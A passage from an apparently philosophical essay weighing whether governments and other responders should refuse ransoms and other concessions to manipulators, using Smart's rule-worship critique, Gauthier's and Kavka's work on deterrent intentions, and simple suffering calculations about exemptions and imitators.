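| Refusal prevents enough cases to outweigh those it leaves unrelieved. | It deters too few, or makes the remaining cases much worse. |
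| In each case, a responder should do what the best general policy requires. | Breaking the policy this once would do more good than keeping it. |

The premises about manipulators seldom hold for every manipulator. Even a responder's own citizens may doubt its policy. In *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024) asked 301 Americans how strongly they agreed that their government's policy is never to concede to terrorists. The average answer was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

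Refusal can increase total suffering even when each condition holds in most cases. Suppose that 90 percent of manipulators believe the policy, 90 percent want only the reward, 90 percent can still change course and 90 percent have nowhere else to turn, with each share independent of the others. Using the earlier figures of 2 for a relieved case and 5 for an unrelieved one, refusal lowers total suffering in 100 cases from 200 to about 142. If each share is 80 percent, refusal raises the total to about 235.

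This calculation assumes that a case gets no worse when it moves to another responder, which may be too optimistic. In King's College London's *Uncoordinated international ban on terrorist kidnap for ransom demands leaves citizens* (2017), Tom Keatinge, who studies terrorist finance, says that kidnappers abuse hostages whose governments refuse in order to put pressure on governments that negotiate. If he is right, refusal by some governments makes their own hostages suffer more and helps kidnappers collect ransoms from other governments.

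### When refusal will deter nobody this time

The philosopher Giles Howdle discusses the humanitarian crisis that Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, orchestrated at the Polish border. He thinks Poland could be justified in refusing to give in if giving in would lead to more such crises and more suffering overall, but he finds it far from obvious that it would. Suppose a responder knows that giving in this time would not have that effect, though refusing is still the best general policy. Refusing in this case will then deter nobody.

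Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep to a rule in such a case. He imagines sailors with an almanac that gives their position correctly 99 percent of the time. It makes sense to use it when they have no time for a full calculation, but a navigator who has done the calculation and is sure of it would be foolish to follow the almanac when the two differ. Smart compares the rule-worshipper to someone who would pick a man to play for Australia because all his brothers had. Likewise, the fact that most refusals reduce suffering is a poor reason to refuse when doing so would not reduce it.

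One reply is that a concession sets a precedent. Smart would agree that this matters, because he counts any loss of faith in a rule among the consequences of breaking it. He therefore tests his view on a secret promise. A man on a desert island promises his dying friend that he will give the friend's money to a jockey club, but after his rescue he gives it to a hospital. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it doesn't weaken anyone's trust in promises. A ransom is rarely that private, since the captors know about it and can take another hostage. The precedent argument therefore applies to most kidnappings, but it fails where the captor acted alone and has since died, or where the distress would have occurred whatever anyone did.

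Smart also separates whether an act is right from whether others should praise it. He thinks the man should give the money to the hospital, and that people who found out would be right to condemn him. Similarly, a government could keep condemning ransoms while accepting that a particular family was right to pay one.

Another reply is that the responder can't be sure which kind of case it faces. Conceding prevents 3 units of suffering in the case at hand. But suppose that, if the responder is wrong to think conceding has no wider effects, it leads to ten more cases of 2 units each. The responder should then concede only if the chance of being wrong is below 15 percent. Smart accepts this sort of caution too. A navigator who often makes mistakes should trust the almanac, and a man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children.

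Responders to kidnapping can be biased too. Across three studies with 1,547 participants, Mertes and colleagues found that most people considered only one side of the dilemma or had an imperfect picture of it, and that telling people about the benefits of concessions increased support for them. A minister who answers to such voters has a reason to make an exception for the current hostage. But bias can also favour refusal. In *When Not to Negotiate*, Mnookin (2003) suspects that people in a conflict commonly exaggerate the costs of negotiating and underestimate the benefits. He favours negotiating by default, except when, for example, the other side can't be relied on to keep a bargain. Uncertainty is a reason to follow a rule that has a good record, but it is unclear whether refusing kidnappers has one.

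### The value of being someone who refuses

On these replies, the right choice still depends on the consequences of the present act. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks an act can be rational even when its own consequences count against it. His example concerns two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The one with the earlier crop needs his neighbour's help, but he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he'll gain nothing by returning it. The neighbour knows this and doesn't help. Both end up harvesting alone, which is worse for each than helping each other.

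Gauthier concludes that people should judge a way of making decisions by all its effects, including what it makes possible. A farmer who returns help even when doing so no longer benefits him can sincerely promise to return it, and therefore gets help. Similarly, a responder who refuses without reconsidering may face fewer threats than one who decides case by case.

However, Gauthier holds that a commitment is rational only if the person expects carrying it out to leave him better off than if he had never made it, and refusal can easily fail this condition. If the farmer gains 10 from the neighbour's help and loses 4 by returning it, he is still 6 ahead after keeping his word. But a responder has to carry out a refusal only after it has failed to deter, and is then left with an unrelieved case at 5 instead of a relieved one at 2.

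In this respect refusal is more like a threat than a promise of help. According to MacIntosh in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing*, Gauthier's 1984 theory supposedly counted both honouring assurances and carrying out deterrent threats as rational, while his 1994 theory counted only the first.

A responder who expects many cases could apply the same test to the whole series. Yielding gives a total of 200, so the earlier 50/20/30 split passes with 190 and the 40/20/40 split fails with 240. A fixed disposition may therefore give a responder a reason to hold firm in a bad case under a good policy, but it can't justify a policy that deters too little. Gauthier also allows a person to change his mind if the situation turns out not to be what he supposed. For example, a carer who has resolved to ignore screaming for attention can respond when she learns that the child has an ear infection.

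Many philosophers deny that if it is rational to commit to an act, it must be rational to carry it out. *On the Rationalist* argues that Gauthier fails to rule out "rational irrationality", in which it is rational to form an intention but irrational to act on it. In *Devils Bargains*, David Lewis also sides with Gregory Kavka against Gauthier. Kavka had described the moral version of the problem.

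### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It can't bluff, because its enemy would probably find out. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people for no sufficient purpose. Kavka argues that this case is an exception to the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. An intention usually matters because it leads to the act, but this one also deters the enemy, which makes the act unnecessary. It can therefore be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

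Kavka also concludes that a rational and good person can't form the intention to retaliate, because he knows he would have decisive reasons not to act on it. He would first have to become a worse person, for instance through re-education that made him care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Pledging to retaliate, however firmly, wouldn't be enough. Kavka thinks it could be right to try to change in this way. He compares three people who face this choice, and suspects that we would most admire the one who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails.

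Kavka's argument only partly extends to refusal. Refusing a ransom is less terrible than destroying cities, since the captor does the killing. But Kavka defends an intention that will very probably work, so the agent is unlikely to have to act on it. In the 50/20/30 split, the responder has to refuse in 50 of every 100 cases, and 30 of the people refused get no relief from anybody. With so many refusals, the responder can't justify the intention by its deterrent effect alone and has to count what each refusal does to its victim.

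Kavka's point about character also applies in practice. An organisation could make its refusals believable by choosing staff who don't mind leaving people in distress. Such staff might deter some kidnappers if they worked in a hostage unit, but on a hospital ward they would also ignore patients whose distress has nothing to do with getting attention.

### What the responder owes the present hostage

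Even a responder who can predict every consequence has to decide whether the person suffering now has a stronger claim than people who may suffer later. Howard (2017) argues in *Kidnapped* that a state's duty to protect its citizens from murder obliges it to pay terrorists' ransoms, though other considerations can override this obligation. He considers the objection that paying makes future kidnappings of citizens abroad more likely, but finds it too weak to override the obligation. He thinks a stronger objection is that a state that pays becomes complicit in the injustices its money funds. He concludes that paying is wrong unless the state can offset its contribution to those injustices.

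Ole Martin Moen gives the future victims more weight. Writing while Somali pirates were holding a Danish couple and their three children, he accepted that refusing to pay would do great harm, but thought paying would do more because ransoms encourage piracy. He and Howard differ partly over how many further kidnappings each ransom causes. Few people would refuse to pay if a ransom led to one more kidnapping in a hundred years, but if it led to ten more, the duty to the present hostage would not settle the matter for most of them.

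Finkelstein (2016), in *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, asks which policy people would choose before knowing whether they would be kidnapped. The death rates reported earlier for hostages of jihadists were 47 percent for Americans and 12 percent for other Westerners. If that difference is due entirely to refusal, a traveller who wants only the lowest chance of dying as a hostage would choose refusal if it prevented more than about three quarters of kidnappings. A planner minimising deaths would use the same threshold.

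Finkelstein doubts that the traveller would agree with the planner, because the traveller might give special weight to keeping a way out of a dire but unlikely situation. That is a reasonable way to think about his own life, but future hostages could say the same about theirs. She also suggests that heavier penalties could deter kidnappers instead, but this would help only where somebody can catch them.

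*Paying ransom for hostages is sometimes the right thing to do*, an article in The Conversation, defends a more qualified duty to pay. It was published after the Islamic State killed Alan Henning, a Salford taxi driver who had been delivering aid in Syria. The article starts from a presumption in favour of paying, but makes exceptions when the price is too high, when payment probably won't secure the hostage's release, and when the hostage went somewhere dangerous against his government's advice. The presumption regains strength if the state sent him there or if many hostages are at risk. The responder can apply these exceptions without knowing whether refusal would deter anybody, because they depend on the hostage and the deal.

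### Exempting people who can't be deterred

A responder might keep the policy but exempt compulsive sufferers. Suppose 70 of 100 cases are compulsive and 30 are strategic, meaning the people behind them stop if they expect no reward.

| Policy | Compulsive cases relieved | Compulsive cases refused | Strategic cases relieved | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to all | 70 | 0 | 30 | 200 |
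| Refuse all | 0 | 70 | 0 | 350 |
| Sort perfectly | 70 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| Sort, with 20 successful imitators | 70 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Sort, with 20 imitators and 15 mistaken refusals | 55 | 15 | 20 | 225 |

Perfect sorting is much better than either simple policy. Sorting still reduces suffering if 20 of the 30 strategic cases pass as compulsive. But if the responder also refuses 15 genuine sufferers by mistake, sorting does more harm than yielding to everyone.

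Each imitator adds 2 to the ideal total of 140, and each mistaken refusal adds 3. With no imitators, the responder can wrongly refuse up to 19 of the 70 genuine sufferers and do better than by yielding to everyone. With 20 imitators, that limit falls to six. A stricter test is worthwhile only if it stops more than three imitators for every two additional genuine sufferers it excludes.

The table assumes that strategic manipulators know beforehand whether they will pass the test. If they don't, a slightly weaker test can do far more harm. Suppose they must spend 20 to try for a reward worth 100, and the test wrongly excludes 10 percent of genuine sufferers. If each manipulator has a 15 percent chance of passing, none of them tries, and the total is 161. If the chance is 25 percent, all 30 try, most fail and go unrelieved, and the total is about 289.

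### Imitation and the evidence for an exemption

An exemption encourages imitation because it shows manipulators which kind of suffering is still rewarded. This can make the suffering more severe as well as more common, as when a charity gives to whichever child looks most ill. If each of the 20 imitated cases involves 4 units of suffering instead of 2, the total is 220 even when the responder makes no mistakes.

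Exemptions can also enter a policy through its wording. Mnookin quotes L. Paul Bremer, a former head of counter-terrorism at the State Department, who said American officials would always talk to anybody about hostages' welfare but would not negotiate, because negotiating implied concessions. But a former Spanish interior minister thought any dialogue with Basque rebels would break Spain's rule. A kidnapper who learns what an official counts as negotiating can ask for something the policy still permits.

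The best evidence for exempting someone is that his distress continues when it brings no reward, as it did for some people in the functional analyses. A man who fakes compulsion has no reason to hurt himself when he is alone, unless he suspects somebody is watching. Severity is weaker evidence, because a manipulator can often increase it, and the number of people who say they can't help themselves is weaker still.

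A responder can sometimes judge a whole class of cases without testing individuals. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that a typical robber of a fast-food restaurant may not weigh risks carefully and probably doesn't know what legal pressures the restaurant faces, whereas kidnappers and ransomware hackers are more likely to plan. If so, a shop that hands over the money loses little deterrence. Robbers would also have difficulty exploiting this exemption from refusal, because most already expect to get the money.

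Evidence gathered before an exemption may not hold afterwards, because nobody yet had a reason to imitate the exempt group. A responder could introduce the exemption in one district and compare it with similar districts. If exempt cases rose from 70 to 85 there and stayed at 70 elsewhere, the extra 15 might be imitators, or they might be genuine sufferers who had previously seen no point in asking for help. To find out, the responder would need to test some of the new cases, ideally in a way the people involved couldn't anticipate. Where help is cheap, giving it to everyone regardless of distress avoids the problem.

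### Refusing without hoping to deter

Refusal can still make sense if it deters nobody, provided that the reward would pay for enough further harm. Let f again be the harm that each reward funds, and suppose that no other responder pays and every refused case goes unrelieved. Refusing adds H − h to the suffering in the case and prevents f, so it does less harm if

f > H − h

With the usual figures, f has to exceed 3. If captors kill when refused and H is 20, f has to exceed 18. Under the worse of the two earlier splits, where refusal also deterred 40 cases, f had to exceed only 0.5. The funding argument therefore has to be considerably stronger without deterrence.

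The remaining argument may be strong enough to justify refusing to pay armed groups. The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) cites an estimate that ransoms had brought such groups $125 million in six years, and argues that this money bought weapons for militants who killed other people. International efforts to stop ransom payments rest partly on the same concern. *Paying Terrorist Ransoms* describes the attempted moratorium on these payments as a measure against terrorist finance.

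This reason applies to the payment, so a responder may be able to avoid it by offering something that buys fewer weapons than cash, such as medicine for the captives or safe passage for the captors.

Howard's objection from complicity can apply even when refusal doesn't reduce the total harm. Suppose a private company will pay the same ransom if the government refuses. The armed group gets its money either way, so the government's refusal prevents none of the later attacks that the ransom funds. That funding gives a government concerned only with total harm no reason to refuse, but one that wants to avoid complicity might still leave the payment to the company.

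Howard allows for payment if the state can offset its contribution to later injustices. A state that paid JNIM might try to offset it by sending guards to villages that the group attacks. It would first have to estimate how much harm the ransom would fund, and the protection would have to be new. If the state had already planned to send those guards, the villagers would be no safer than if it had not paid, and JNIM would have the ransom.
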